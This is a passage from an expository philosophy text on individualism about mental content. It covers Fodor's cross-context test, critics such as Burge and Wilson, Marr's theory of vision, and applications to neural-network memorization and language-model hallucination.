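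The test may also exclude too much. The connection between wanting water and asking for water seems to be conceptual whatever one compares it with. Someone who wants gin asks for gin, and that connection is just as close. So a desire for water and a desire for gin would not be different causal powers with respect to asking for things, yet any psychologist will want to tell those desires apart. If the test counts against thoughts of water and thoughts of XYZ being *different* causal powers, it seems to count equally against their being causal powers at all with respect to asking and drilling. It then gives no support to narrow contents in particular.

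Fodor allowed that a property might fail to be a causal power through one of its effects and still be one through another, so he could reply that a desire for gin makes a person's lips move differently than a desire for water does, and that this is not a conceptual truth. But this reply distinguishes the two desires only by the lip movements they cause, not by descriptions of behavior as asking or drilling, and Fodor had set out to vindicate explanations that use those descriptions.

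### Changing the surroundings and keeping the person

Several philosophers have since tried to save the cross-context test. *Individualism and the Cross Contexts Test* (1997) offers a refined version, meant to meet two objections and keep the test usable in Fodor's argument. The first objection, the planet problem, is that the test counts some explanatory relational properties as causally irrelevant. The second is that laws in sciences such as psychology and biology have exceptions. Thirsty people drink, other things being equal, and a man whose glass falls on the floor doesn't refute this. If the test is read as looking for any context where two things' effects differ, a single odd context would be enough to separate states that fall under the same law.

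Mahdavi and Zakeri (2018), in *Examination of Fodor's Across-Context Test in Favour of Individualism*, defend the test against Robert Van Gulick, Frederick Adams and Burge. Van Gulick grants that some differences of context do not affect the causal powers of mental states, but thinks that many do for certain explanatory purposes. Mahdavi and Zakeri agree with Fodor that this begs the question. They conclude that the test is still a suitable criterion for whether twins have the same causal powers.

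Gaukroger (2016) gives the fullest defense, in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*. Mental states have intrinsic properties, such as the state of the brain, and relational ones, such as having arisen on a planet with H2O. To find out which of them cause behavior, she proposes keeping the intrinsic properties fixed, varying the relational ones and seeing whether the behavior changes. She argues that it never does. This "behaviour isolation" approach relies on ordinary judgments about what people would do if their histories had been different, rather than on a theory of what ideal science would look like.

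Some of the apparent counterexamples are easy to answer. Oscar drinks water and Twin Oscar drinks XYZ, but if someone switched them without their knowledge, each would drink what the other drinks now. Gaukroger compares this to a toaster, which has the power to make toast even if nobody has ever plugged it in. The same power can have different results, or none, depending on the surroundings.

Burge devised a harder case, in which both Oscars are on a spaceship with equal stocks of H2O and XYZ. Chloe, who serves the drinks, has followed their lives and knows which planet each man grew up on. When Oscar asks for "water" she brings him H2O, and when Twin Oscar makes the same sounds she brings him XYZ. The men's location and brains are the same, but their requests have different physical effects. Burge concluded that the men have different causal powers by Fodor's own test.

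Gaukroger answers that the context is not quite the same, because Chloe has different beliefs about the two men. She formed these beliefs by observing where the men lived and inferring what their thoughts were about. The contents of their thoughts did not cause her beliefs. If the men changed places while she was fetching the drinks, she would bring each of them the wrong one. Gaukroger adds that if Burge's reasoning worked, and Chloe disliked people from Twin Earth enough to hit them, then thoughts about XYZ would have the power to cause a punch in the face.

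The same reply works against the Quiz Show Olympics, because a translator who knows where Ann and Bea grew up is in Chloe's position. It works less well against Baker's point that an answer can be correct without anyone noticing, because Ann's answer is true whether or not a translator does anything. An individualist can only respond that the truth of Ann's answer does not make her behavior different.

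Gareth Evans described two men in the same internal state, each looking for his cat and thinking "my cat is in this room". They will search different rooms. Putting them in the same room would remove this difference, because each man's thought is about the room he is in. Gaukroger accepts that her approach can't be applied here. But she points out that anti-individualists usually rely on a person's history, such as Oscar's past dealings with water, and a change of place doesn't change that. One can therefore still switch the twins and compare them.

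Adams objects that an intention is part of an intentional action. If a switched Oscar drinks XYZ, he does so by mistake, while Twin Oscar would have drunk it on purpose, so they behave differently in the same room. Gaukroger replies, as Egan did to a similar objection, that this assumes the point in dispute, and she calls the result a stalemate. She also doubts that "by mistake" is the right description. If Dora drinks water without knowing it contains poison, it is odd to say that she did not drink the water intentionally.

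By the end of the paper, Gaukroger treats sameness of behavior as a question of classification, which may have no single correct answer. This weakens the comparison with an experiment. An experimenter can tell whether two liquids have reached the same temperature without deciding what counts as the same, but nobody can do this for two requests.

Gaukroger therefore also defends her classification as useful for prediction. Suppose an observer knows the state of a man's brain but not which Oscar he is or where he is. She can predict that he will drink the watery liquid around him. If she also learns that he is on Earth, she can predict that he will drink H2O. If she learns instead that he grew up on Twin Earth, she may predict that he will drink XYZ, and she will be wrong if someone has since moved him to Earth. His history adds nothing to her prediction once she knows his brain state and location,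 and it can mislead her if she doesn't know his location.

### A flag and a report of a crack

As long as one describes the output as a flag, the two road networks have the same causal powers on all three readings of the cross-context test, because the copies raise their flags for exactly the same inputs. Under this description, the behavior-isolation approach gives the same result when one keeps the circuit fixed and changes the road.

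Fodor's second test does not apply here, because his schema requires two effects with different properties. It does apply to two activations of different strengths. An activation of 0.4 raises the flag and an activation of 0 leaves it down. This connection is not a conceptual truth, because the engineer could have set the threshold at 0.5. So by both tests, the strength of an activation makes a difference to its causal powers.

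Suppose instead that copy A reports cracks and copy B reports shadows. The result of the cross-context test then depends on what makes something a report of a crack. If it is the road the copy is currently watching, the content is like the room in Evans's example, or like being a planet, and the copies trade contents when they trade places. The test then shows no difference in causal power.

The content might instead come from the purpose for which the repair crew installed copy A. It would then stay with the copy when the copy is moved, as Ann's belief stays with her. On the surveyors' road, copy A would still report cracks, usually falsely, where copy B had correctly reported shadows. The copies would differ on all three readings, although neither circuit has changed and every flag goes up just as before.

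The no-conceptual-connection test removes this difference again. If a flag reports whatever the activation behind it represents, then it is a conceptual truth that an activation representing a crack produces a report of a crack. Someone who follows Baker could look for a further effect with no such link. For example, the crew sends a truck when copy A raises its flag but not when copy B does, and the idea of representing a crack does not include trucks. But suppose that one dispatcher handles both copies and tells them apart by the serial number plates on their cases. If someone swaps the plates, the trucks will go out for copy B's flags. The dispatcher responds to the plate, much as Chloe responded to what she knew about the two men.

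Gaukroger's point about prediction also applies here. Suppose nine in ten of the thin dark lines on the crew's road are cracks, but only two in ten of those on the surveyors' road, and both copies flag every such line. Someone moves copy A to the surveyors' road overnight. An engineer who goes by the description "reports cracks" will expect nine in ten of its flags to fall on cracks, but only two in ten will. An engineer who knows the weights and the mix of lines on the new road will predict two in ten without knowing where the copy was before.

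## Scientific kinds defined by history or surroundings

Fodor's case for individualism rests on a claim about science in general, so his critics looked at how scientists classify things. Geologists call a rock igneous if it solidified from molten material, and sedimentary if it formed from sand, shells or other deposits that settled and hardened. They can usually tell the two apart with a hand lens, since cooling tends to leave interlocking crystals and settling tends to leave cemented grains. But the texture is only evidence of how the rock formed. If a laboratory could assemble an exact copy of a piece of granite atom by atom, the copy would look igneous under any lens but would not be igneous, because it never cooled from a melt.

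Wilson gives further examples from medicine and biology. Physicians distinguish syphilis from yaws and pinta, two closely related diseases, by the bacterium that causes it. They group viral diseases together because viruses cause them, although their effects on patients vary widely. Biologists who follow Ernst Mayr define a species as a community of populations that occupies a particular niche and breeds only within itself, so an organism's species depends on its relations to other organisms. Wilson concludes that two organisms could be biochemically identical and still belong to different species, if their populations were reproductively isolated and had separate ancestries.

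Biologists also sort organs by what they are for. Burge imagines two physically indistinguishable organs, one that pumps blood and one that pumps digestive waste. By the cross-context test they have the same causal powers, since each would do the other's job if a surgeon swapped them, but only one is a heart. Crawford reports that Burge thinks Fodor goes wrong by treating an organ's normal environment as one context among many, which in effect turns biology into physics. Crawford extends the argument to a brain kept alive in a vat, which Fodor had described as a special case of a twin. If psychologists may use only the causal powers that a brain keeps wherever it goes, they may use only those that a person shares with a brain in a vat, which does nothing that a psychologist would recognize as behavior.

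Wilson argues that biologists cite relational kinds as causes, as well as using them to name what they want to explain. This is his answer to an individualist who might say that scientists switch to intrinsic properties when they name causes. For example, biologists explain why hedgehogs have coped worse than raccoons with human encroachment on their habitats by citing the fact that hedgehogs are highly specialized, meaning that they have a narrower range of survival strategies than competing species. Wilson allows that whether the relations themselves cause anything is a further and more controversial question, but he thinks it is hard to deny that they do once one accepts that relational kinds appear as causes in good explanations.

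Wilson considers a related objection about criminals, whom sociologists classify by their relation to the law. The objection is that unless criminals share some inner cause of their behavior, the category is as empty as that of witches. Wilson replies that the category of witches depended on a false theory, whereas people break laws whether or not anyone has a theory of why. Each crime must have some cause, but the causes can differ from crime to crime.

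### Two senses of "causal power"

The examples show that Fodor's argument is flawed, and Wilson attributes the flaw to its use of "causal powers" in two senses. In the restricted sense, a thing's causal powers are only its intrinsic ones, such as a key's power to open locks of a certain shape. In the extended sense, they also include extrinsic ones, such as the key's power to open a particular front door, and some facts about the thing's history and relations.

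Step 2 of the argument, that scientists sort things by their causal powers, is true only in the extended sense of "causal powers", because geologists and biologists do not sort only by restricted powers. Step 3, that causal powers supervene on local microstructure, is true only in the restricted sense, because extrinsic powers depend on a thing's surroundings. Since no single sense makes both steps true, the conclusion about psychology does not follow.

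Fodor tried to allow for relational kinds by saying that a science may classify things by a relational property if that property affects their causal powers. Being a planet affects a rock's path, which determines what it can bump into. Robert Stalnaker objected that this changes the thesis. Individualism was the view that scientists sort things by their causal powers, and sorting by whatever affects those powers is far more liberal, since the environment plainly affects what things can do. Wilson agrees and distinguishes the influence of a thing's present relations, such as orbiting a star, from that of past events, such as training or taking a drug. If scientists may sort by either influence, they can put two exact duplicates under different kinds, which individualism forbids.

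Fodor's 1991 paper has the same problem. He counts having been dropped in transit and having been inoculated against smallpox as causal powers. A duplicate built this morning would have neither, so Fodor is using the extended sense of "causal power" there. But he still presents individualism as requiring local supervenience.

Wilson's distinction also explains the contradiction that Baker found among Fodor's three claims about microstructure, causal powers and planets. The claims are consistent if "causal powers" has the restricted sense in the claim that causal powers supervene on microstructure, and the extended sense in the claim that planets differ in their causal powers from everything else. Two identical rocks can then differ in that only one is a planet. But on this reading the argument fails, because nothing follows about whether psychologists may sort duplicates differently. Baker's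 own remedy is to give up the supervenience claim. As she points out, this also removes the motive for excluding broad contents. If causal powers in general need not supervene on microstructure, it is unclear why mental ones must.

A more radical view is that two things have the same or different causal powers only relative to a way of sorting them. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, takes this view from Ron McClamrock and uses it to defend broad contents. The twins then have the same causal powers for the purposes of neuroscience, but may still differ for the purposes of psychology. This seems too permissive by itself, because the physicist who believes in H-particles could defend his kinds in the same way. One would still have to ask whether a way of sorting things explains anything.

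### Weight, mass and provisional kinds

The best answer open to individualists, which Wilson raised on their behalf, is that relational kinds are provisional and are replaced by intrinsic ones, as weight was replaced by mass. A woman with a mass of 70 kilograms weighs 686 newtons on Earth, where gravity pulls with 9.8 newtons on each kilogram, and 112 newtons on the Moon, where it pulls with 1.6. Physicists explain both weights by multiplying her mass, which is the same in both places, by the local strength of gravity. In Wilson's other example, the damaged gene distinguishes the Hiroshima victims who get the cancer from those who do not, which the historical category could not do.

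Wilson accepts that scientists sometimes revise their kinds in this way, but not that they always can. He thinks the step from weight to mass worked because weight divides cleanly into an internal and an external part, and Newton's theory used both. He thinks neither condition holds for planets or species. An astronomer who ignores what a rock orbits does not get a better concept of a planet, because nothing about the rock by itself makes it one.

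The planet example may be weaker than Wilson thinks. To predict the Earth's path, an astronomer needs the masses, positions and velocities of the Earth and the Sun, but she does not need to classify either as a planet or a star. The relation between the two bodies still matters, but she can state it separately, as an individualist would want.

Wilson makes a stronger case in his 1993 paper, where he considers Colin McGinn's proposal that every causal factor divides into a power and a set of parameters. If a knife is sharp in New York on Halloween 1990, for example, its sharpness is a power, and the place and date are parameters that can vary without changing that power. Wilson tries to divide "highly specialized" in the same way, as the term is used in the generalization that highly specialized species tend to die out in ecological catastrophes.

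One could replace the generalization with a list of what each species can physically do in each environment. The list would describe intrinsic powers but would leave out what the doomed species have in common. The generalization covers both a hedgehog and a specialized beetle, even though they can do quite different things.

One could also replace "highly specialized" with "inflexible in its behavior", which would keep the generalization. But Wilson argues that inflexibility, in the relevant sense, depends on the competition and so is not intrinsic. A species could stop being inflexible, without any change in its members, if even more specialized rivals moved in around it. So the replacement either loses the generalization or is still relational. Wilson thinks scientists in many fields developed relational kinds because these let them explain different cases together.

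He compares this with Fodor's own example about money. Every payment has a physical description, but coins, notes and gold have little in common physically, so an economist who gave only the physical details would miss why the payments are alike. Fodor used the example to argue that sciences such as economics do not reduce to physics.

The individualist's reply seems right for the two road networks. The description "crack representation" divides into an activation and a fact about the road at least as easily as weight divides, and the circuit's arithmetic is a theory that can use the activation. The reply is less clearly right for people, since nobody has a comparable theory of narrow contents.

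Some individualists do not concede that scientific practice favors their opponents. *Alternative Individualism* (Walsh, 1999) distinguishes an orthodox from an alternative reading of individualism, both consistent with the principles that scientists sort by causal powers and that causal powers supervene on intrinsic states. Walsh defends the alternative reading by pointing to how developmental geneticists classify homeobox genes, a family of genes that help to lay out an embryo's body. Wilson also appeals to the practice of particular sciences but reaches a different verdict on individualism.

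### Permission is not a recommendation

Wilson concludes only that individualists cannot derive individualism in psychology from the nature of science, and he says it would be rash to infer that it is false. Individualists could still argue that psychology is a special case, or that some relational kinds, including those of psychology, can be replaced by intrinsic ones. But they would have to examine the psychology to show this. Baker likewise says she is not claiming that psychologists must sort by broad contents.

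Crawford, who faulted Fodor for generalizing from a few relational properties that do not affect causal powers, also warns anti-individualists against the opposite mistake. Examples such as species and planets do not show that broad contents affect the causal powers of mental states. He complains that Burge gives many good examples of relational properties that affect causal powers but never argues directly that the contents in his own thought experiments do. Crawford recommends examining relational properties one at a time, which can be done for the relational kinds that researchers already use to study neural networks.

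### Memorized text

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Sometimes it reproduces a passage from its training data, and researchers then say that it has memorized the passage. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, which appeared in 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave an exact definition. A passage s is extractable with k tokens of context if there is a string p of k tokens such that:

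1. p followed by s occurs in the training data;
2. the model produces s when someone gives it p as a prompt and it always picks the most probable next token.

Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile, the large text dataset it was trained on. They also found that larger models memorize more, that longer prompts bring out more memorized text, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in the data.

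Like weight, the definition divides cleanly into an internal part and an external part. The model's weights determine whether condition 2 holds, while condition 1 concerns an archive that may no longer exist. An individualist can therefore propose dropping condition 1 and sorting passages only by whether the model produces them. Predictions of what the trained model will do would be unaffected, because if the model continues p with s, it will do so whether or not s came from the archive.

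But the finding about repeated passages does not hold for the category defined by condition 2 alone, which also covers text that was never in the training data. Given the numbers from 1 to 50, a good model will probably continue with 51, even if that exact sequence did not occur in its training data. Deleting duplicates from the data should make the model less likely to recite a much-copied poem but should have little effect on its counting. An engineer who wants to know which outputs will change needs a category that distinguishes the poem from the counting.

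Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, could perhaps supply a category based on internal workings. They might find that networks recite in one way and calculate in another. "Recited" would then relate to "memorized" as "has a damaged gene" relates to "victim of the Hiroshima bombing". But the new category could not match the original in every case, because two training sets can produce the same weights. For example, a network might have a single weight w, which it outputs for every input. If training minimizes the average squared error, w ends up as the average of the training values. Training values of 0.5 and 0.5 give w = 0.5, and so do 0.2 and 0.8. The two networks are identical, but only the first outputs a value from its training data.

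So the internal substitute supports generalizations about what a trained network will output, but not about how training produces such networks. Lalor discusses a distinction of Fred Dretske's that fits this case well. Dretske grants that a state's intrinsic properties bring about each particular effect, and adds that its history can explain why states of that type came to cause effects of that type. Here, the weights explain why this prompt produces the poem today, while the poem's hundreds of appearances in the archive explain why the network has weights that do this.

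An individualist can accept that the poem's presence in the training data explains the output, but assign that explanation to the study of training, much as Stich kept a person's past out of psychology. Knowing that the poem was in the data helps predict the output mainly for someone who cannot run the model.

People also care about memorization because of privacy. If a model prints a stranger's telephone number, it may have learned the number from a document in its training data, or it may have produced digits that happen to match hers. The output is the same in both cases, but the model has leaked a record only in the first.

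### Hallucinated statements

Researchers use "hallucination" in several ways, but the central case is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Whether a statement is false depends on the world, so this kind is relational too. Suppose a model's training data contained nothing about the birthdays of 730 minor officials, and the model gives a birthday for each, in effect choosing at random. About two of the answers will be right and the other 728 or so will be hallucinations, even though the model produced them all in the same way.

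Here the obvious internal substitute is guessing, and researchers have a way to measure it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how widely they spread. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the answers in each group, the spread, which they call semantic entropy, is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

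If a model gives the same birthday ten times out of ten, H is 0. If its ten answers divide evenly among five dates, each share is 0.2 and H is about 1.6, using natural logarithms. Calculating H doesn't require knowing the official's real birthday. Two copies of the network have the same chances of giving each answer, so their H values differ only by random variation, even if one copy is on a Twin Earth where the official was born in another month.

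Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only the hallucinations they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They set aside errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from its data. If thousands of web pages give the same wrong date for a battle, the model may give that date every time. H is then 0, as it would be for a correct answer that the model always gives.

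For some purposes the substitute is better than the original. An engineer can infer from a high score that the model will probably answer differently if asked again, whether its guess was lucky or unlucky. Guesses and learned errors also need different remedies. An engineer might train the model to admit that it does not know the birthdays, but she would have to correct the data to fix the error about the battle. "Hallucination" groups unlucky guesses with learned errors and separates them from lucky guesses, so it is a poor category for explaining why a model produces what it does.

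But we cannot tell from the substitute whether the answer is correct. Someone who sends an official a birthday card on the date the model gave needs to know whether the date is right, and they cannot learn that from any score that is the same on Earth and Twin Earth.

The truth of a model's answers may also affect how people respond to them. Lalor reports Colin Allen's example of a forged $20 bill, which buys as much as a genuine one, but arguably only because the police keep most forgeries out of circulation. Similarly, a false answer from a chatbot may convince people as easily as a true one, but only while most of the chatbot's answers are true. If that is right, a generalization about which answers people believe has to include truth. An individualist can reply that the proportion of true answers affects people only through what they have learned about the chatbot, so the difference lies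 in the users, not the network.

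## Burge's appeal to Marr's theory of vision

Wilson and Egan both concluded that general facts about science cannot settle whether psychology is individualistic, so one has to look at particular psychological theories. Burge had already done this in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), using the theory of human vision that David Marr, a British neuroscientist at MIT, set out in *Vision* (1982). Burge argued that Marr sorted visual states by what they represent in the perceiver's surroundings. If Burge was right, one of the most admired theories in psychology is anti-individualist, whatever Fodor's principles imply.

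### From a flat image to a scene

Marr wanted to explain how the brain gets from the flat image on the retina to the perception of solid objects at various distances, and he thought that a complete explanation would have three levels. He illustrated them with a cash register, an example that Francescotti (1991) retells in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*. The computational level covers what the machine calculates and why this suits its task. The register adds, which suits shopping because the bill should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up, and because returning an item should cancel its price. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps by which it adds them, for example with Arabic numerals and a rule for carrying. The hardware level covers how gears, chips or neurons carry out those steps.

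Marr divided seeing into stages. On his account, the retina first blurs the image slightly and then compares the brightness at each point with the brightness around it. He wrote the result as

∇²G * I(x, y),

where I(x, y) is the brightness at each point, G is a bell-shaped blurring function, the asterisk means that the filter is applied all over the image, and ∇² measures how sharply the brightness curves. A one-dimensional version without the blur adds the brightness of a pixel's two neighbors and subtracts twice its own. In a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the four inner pixels give 0, 0.6, −0.6 and 0. The value changes sign exactly where dark gives way to light. Marr called such a point a zero-crossing.

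Marr proposed that the visual system uses several filters with different amounts of blur, whose results must then be combined. He pointed out that brightness changes in an image come from changes in the lighting, in the distance or angle of a surface, or in how much light the surface reflects, and that each of these happens at a particular place. So if fine and coarse filters have zero-crossings at the same spot, a single physical change probably caused both. The combined result is the primal sketch, which describes the image as a pattern of edges, bars, blobs and line endings, each with a position, length, width and orientation.

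Later processes use motion, differences between the two eyes' images, and other clues to build the 2.5-D sketch, which represents the distance and orientation of each visible surface relative to the viewer. Finally, the system builds a 3-D model of whole objects, which Marr thought was composed of "generalized cones", shapes made by moving a cross-section along an axis.

Many different scenes could produce the same image, so Marr proposed that the visual system relies on assumptions that are usually true. To judge depth from two eyes, for example, it has to work out which point in one image corresponds to which point in the other. It can usually do so by matching each item in one image with at most one item in the other, and by assuming that depth varies smoothly almost everywhere. The first rule works because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and the second because matter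 comes in cohesive objects with mostly smooth surfaces.

Shimon Ullman, a colleague of Marr's, gave a similar account of how people see shape from motion. His rigidity assumption is that if the moving points in an image fit exactly one rigid body, the visual system should interpret them as that body. He proved that three different views of four points on a rigid body determine the points' arrangement in space, provided the points do not lie in one plane. The views must be orthographic, like the shadows an object casts in sunlight, and they leave open a mirror-image arrangement with near and far exchanged. The assumption can be false, as when dots on a flat screen move like dots on a turning glass cylinder and viewers see a cylinder.

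Egan (1992) explains in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content* that the assumption that most objects are rigid is built into a visual mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism will recover information about the world if the assumption is true. The brain does not need to contain a statement of the assumption. The same mechanism could exist in a world where most objects were not rigid, though an animal with it might not survive long there.

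### Shadows and cracks

Egan sets out Burge's argument in seven steps, which come to this:

1. Marr's theory attributes states that represent things.
2. It sorts these states partly by the physical things that normally cause them and that they normally apply to.
3. So if different things had regularly caused them, the states would have had different contents.
4. One can conceive of different surroundings, perhaps with different optical laws, that would regularly cause the same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
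5. In those surroundings, the person's visual states would have different contents, although her physical history might be the same.
6. Marr's theory sorts some perceptual states by their contents.
7. So individualism is false of the theory of vision.

Burge's case for step 4 concerns a perceiver, P, who often sees thin shadows as shadows. Occasionally a crack of the same width sends the same light to her eyes, and she mistakes it for a shadow. Burge then imagines that P's body goes through the same physical history in surroundings where cracks produce all of those patterns of light and shadows produce none. He concludes that her visual state there correctly represents a crack. The actual P's state represents a shadow, even when she is looking at a crack.

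Much of the argument's force comes from Marr's aim of explaining how people see things as they are. If a theorist took P's state to represent a shadow in the other surroundings too, a theory meant to explain accurate vision would imply that she is wrong there nearly every time. Burge saw some truth in the slogan that "mistakes presuppose a background of veridicality", that is, of accurate perception.

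The case needs careful construction because, if it mattered to P's ancestors whether a dark line was a crack or a shadow, natural selection would presumably have given them different visual systems in the two places, leaving no duplicates to compare. Morton (1993), in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory*, thinks that Burge offers no convincing concrete examples, although he sees nothing impossible in the idea. The two road networks avoid the problem because an engineer can install the same circuit anywhere. But an engineer chose their weights by hand, so they lack the history among shadows or cracks that Burge's argument relies on.

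### Is representation part of the theory?

Burge called step 1 evident, because Marr describes the upper levels of his theory in terms of what the states represent. Egan disagrees. She points out that the blobs and edges of the primal sketch are features of the image, and that Marr said the zero-crossings from a single filter are not "physically meaningful". She also argues that, even if Marr had described every state in terms of something in the world, these descriptions might not belong to the theory. Physicists distinguish a theory from the models that make it easier to understand. Niels Bohr, for example, presented his theory of the atom through relatively familiar notions. Egan thinks Marr's descriptions in terms of the world have a similar role, and she later called such descriptions a gloss.

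To support this, Egan imagines moving one of Marr's subjects to surroundings where, according to Burge, the subject's visual states would have different contents and Marr's theory would no longer be true of her. Egan finds this implausible, because the subject's visual system would still compute the same functions with the same algorithms and neurons. Burge can answer the case as Egan describes it, because he ties contents to normal causes. Someone who moved yesterday would presumably keep her old contents, just as Ann kept her belief about jade in Baker's quiz show. But Egan could make the same point about a duplicate who had always lived in the other surroundings, since it would be odd if vision scientists there needed a different theory.

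Egan suggests three reasons why Marr might nonetheless have described visual states by reference to the external world. Such descriptions make the mathematics easier to follow. They show how vision helps people get around in their actual surroundings. They also show that the theory answers its original question of how people recover the shapes of objects from flat images.

Morton thinks the last two reasons concede too much for Egan's purposes. On his reading, a theorist working at Marr's computational level shows that calculating a certain function is enough to extract the information that vision needs. To do this, the theorist must describe the function, state the conditions under which its results are true of the scene, and explain why the world usually meets these conditions. For example, without rigid bodies, Ullman's theorem would be only a fact about lists of numbers, and we would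 have no reason to expect a brain that calculates with them to find out the shape of anything.

Morton also calls Egan's point about the primal sketch a red herring, because an early state still has content even if it represents only a feature of the image. One can therefore ask whether duplicates must share that content. He adds that natural constraints already matter at this stage, since Marr explained why zero-crossings are worth detecting by appealing to the fact that surface features are in particular places.

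Egan would accept most of what Morton says about Ullman's theorem. In her 1992 paper she says one can explain a perceiver's success by adding assumptions about the normal environment to the computational theory. Morton counts these assumptions as part of the theory, whereas Egan counts them as a supplement to it. To argue against Burge, she only needs to show that step 1 is not evident, and Morton's reply does not make it evident.

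### A content that covers both

Gabriel Segal, in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989), accepted that Marr's theory attributes contents but denied step 2. On his view, the contents are narrow because they are more general than Burge supposed. In both surroundings, P's state represents something like a thin dark mark, which may be a crack or a shadow. Segal held that what a state represents at one stage of vision depends closely on what the next stage uses. If later stages treat cracks and shadows alike, nothing in the theory justifies the more specific content.

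This changes which of P's perceptions count as mistakes. Burge holds that she misperceives the occasional crack as a shadow, while Segal holds that her visual state is accurate and that she makes a mistake only if she then judges that the mark is a shadow.

Egan objects that such contents would have to be "wildly disjunctive". P's state would have to represent a crack or a shadow or a hair or a pencil line, and so on for every possible normal cause. She also doubts that such a content could explain anything in later processing that a feature of the image, with no content, could not explain just as well.

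Segal could reply that "thin dark mark" is not a list, just as "red" is not a list of tomatoes and fire engines. This reply is fairly convincing for the primal sketch, where the cases share a common appearance. It is harder to apply to the 2.5-D sketch. The state that represents a surface two meters away and tilted to the left might also be caused by a screen of moving dots, a pair of flat pictures in a stereoscope or, in a world with other optical laws, something quite different. These causes have little in common apart from their shared effect on the visual system.

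### The same brain under two interpretations

Morton's own position depends on a standard definition of computing. Let P now stand for the physical process that takes each state c of a mechanism to the next state, and let I be an interpretation that assigns each state something it stands for. The mechanism computes a function F if, for every state c,

I(P(c)) = F(I(c)).

Suppose, for example, that one cell fires once a second for every millimeter of a dark line's width, and makes a second cell fire twice as fast. Where the lines are cracks twice as deep as they are wide, a theorist can interpret the second cell's rate as a depth. A line 3 millimeters wide makes the cells fire 3 and 6 times a second, and the crack is 6 millimeters deep. Elsewhere, the lines are shadows of overhead wires, which happen to hang two meters up for every millimeter of the shadow's width. There the theorist can interpret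 the same rate as a height of 6 meters, so the cells compute depth under one interpretation and height under the other.

With no restrictions on I, the definition implies that every physical system computes every function, so a theorist needs some reason to prefer one interpretation. Morton thinks that the natural constraints in the environment can provide one. He concedes to Burge that two theorists could have good reasons to interpret the same neural processes differently in different surroundings, but he insists that, within either theory, the same neural state must always have the same content. If a theorist could switch P's content from "shadow" to "crack" whenever there was a crack, every perception would be true, and the theory would explain nothing about how P gets things right.

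The restriction also follows from how visual processes work, as Morton had argued in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*. The rules for matching the two eyes' images work the same way whether or not their results are true. Someone who stares at wallpaper with a repeating pattern may match a flower in one eye's image with its neighbor in the other, and so see the wall at the wrong distance. This counts as an error only if her state keeps its usual content when its normal cause is absent.

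Oron Shagrir's *Content Computation and Externalism* lists Morton, in a footnote, among the interpreters of Marr who take visual content to be narrow. This classification fits Morton's rule for a single theory but not his view that a different theory could be correct for the same brain in a different environment. Egan could describe Morton's example as one theory with two interpretations. She and Morton agree about the cells and the two kinds of ground, but disagree about whether a different interpretation makes a different theory.

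Martin Davies, who sided with Burge, describes a case where identical circuits do different jobs. A component of the visual system, the "visex", works out the surface structure of objects from differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in some creature's auditory system, the "audex", works out certain properties of sounds. A vision scientist will say that the visex represents surfaces, and a hearing scientist that the audex represents sounds.

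Egan uses the same case against Davies. If a surgeon exchanged the two components, neither creature would notice any difference, so the components are computationally the same. She thinks describing one as representing surfaces and the other as representing sounds does not make them different mechanisms, although it helps explain what each does for the creature that has it. An individualist can also reply that individualism concerns whole individuals, and a creature with a visex connected to its eyes differs internally from one with an audex connected to its ears. Davies's case shows that a component's content can depend on what is outside the component, but P and her duplicate have the same connections.

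### Using the world to find out what a state represents

Francescotti accepts that Marr's theory refers to the environment throughout, but denies that anything about individualism follows from this. We can use a fact to find out what kind of thing something is without holding that its kind depends on that fact. A locksmith may learn the shape of a worn key by trying it in various locks, but the key would have had the same shape if the locks had never existed.

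Francescotti imagines psychologists who use Marr's method to study an unfamiliar species, while believing that what an animal's visual states represent depends only on its brain. Before they can propose any mechanisms, they must find out whether the animals can tell an edge from a shadow and whether they see objects as solid. If the animals are bad at seeing depth, the psychologists will probably not attribute representations of generalized cones to them. So facts about the surroundings affect which contents the psychologists attribute, even though they believe that animals with identical brains must have the same contents. Francescotti thinks that this story is coherent and that Burge would have to say otherwise.

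Francescotti's story shows that Marr's method is consistent with individualism. It does not explain how a brain could determine by itself that one of its states represents an edge, and Francescotti supposes that his psychologists believe it does. He claims only that Marr's theory is neutral about individualism.

Francescotti also considers the reply, on Burge's behalf, that a visual system cannot process information about its surroundings unless it usually gets them right, so a duplicate in very different surroundings must have different contents. He answers that Marr needs only the typical human to see accurately, and an unlucky individual in a place that does not suit his eyes could be wrong most of the time. This deals with a single misplaced person, but Burge can describe a whole species that has always lived among cracks, and P's duplicate would then be typical of its species.

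Like Segal, but with a different argument, Keith Butler concludes in *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996) that Marr's theory gives no reason to think that visual states are anti-individualist kinds. He also defends the debate itself against Lawrence Shapiro's argument that it was misguided from the start.

### Constancies and accuracy

Burge later made his case without relying on Marr's wording. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation. Perception involves constancies, which are capacities to represent the same property when the stimulation varies. A white shirt looks white in both sun and shade, even though it may reflect less light in the shade than a gray shirt does in the sun. Perceptual states are also accurate or inaccurate, so a psychologist who explains how they form explains how people come to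 see things correctly or incorrectly. In an interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge presents anti-individualism about perception as a framework that perceptual psychologists had assumed without stating it.

The book also includes the general principle that, to represent some subject matter, an individual's state "must be associated with some veridical representational states" that bear suitable relations to that subject matter (quoted in *Tyler Burge's Main Claims*, 2011). On this principle, P could not see things as shadows in surroundings where nobody had ever perceived a shadow or had any other suitable connection with one.

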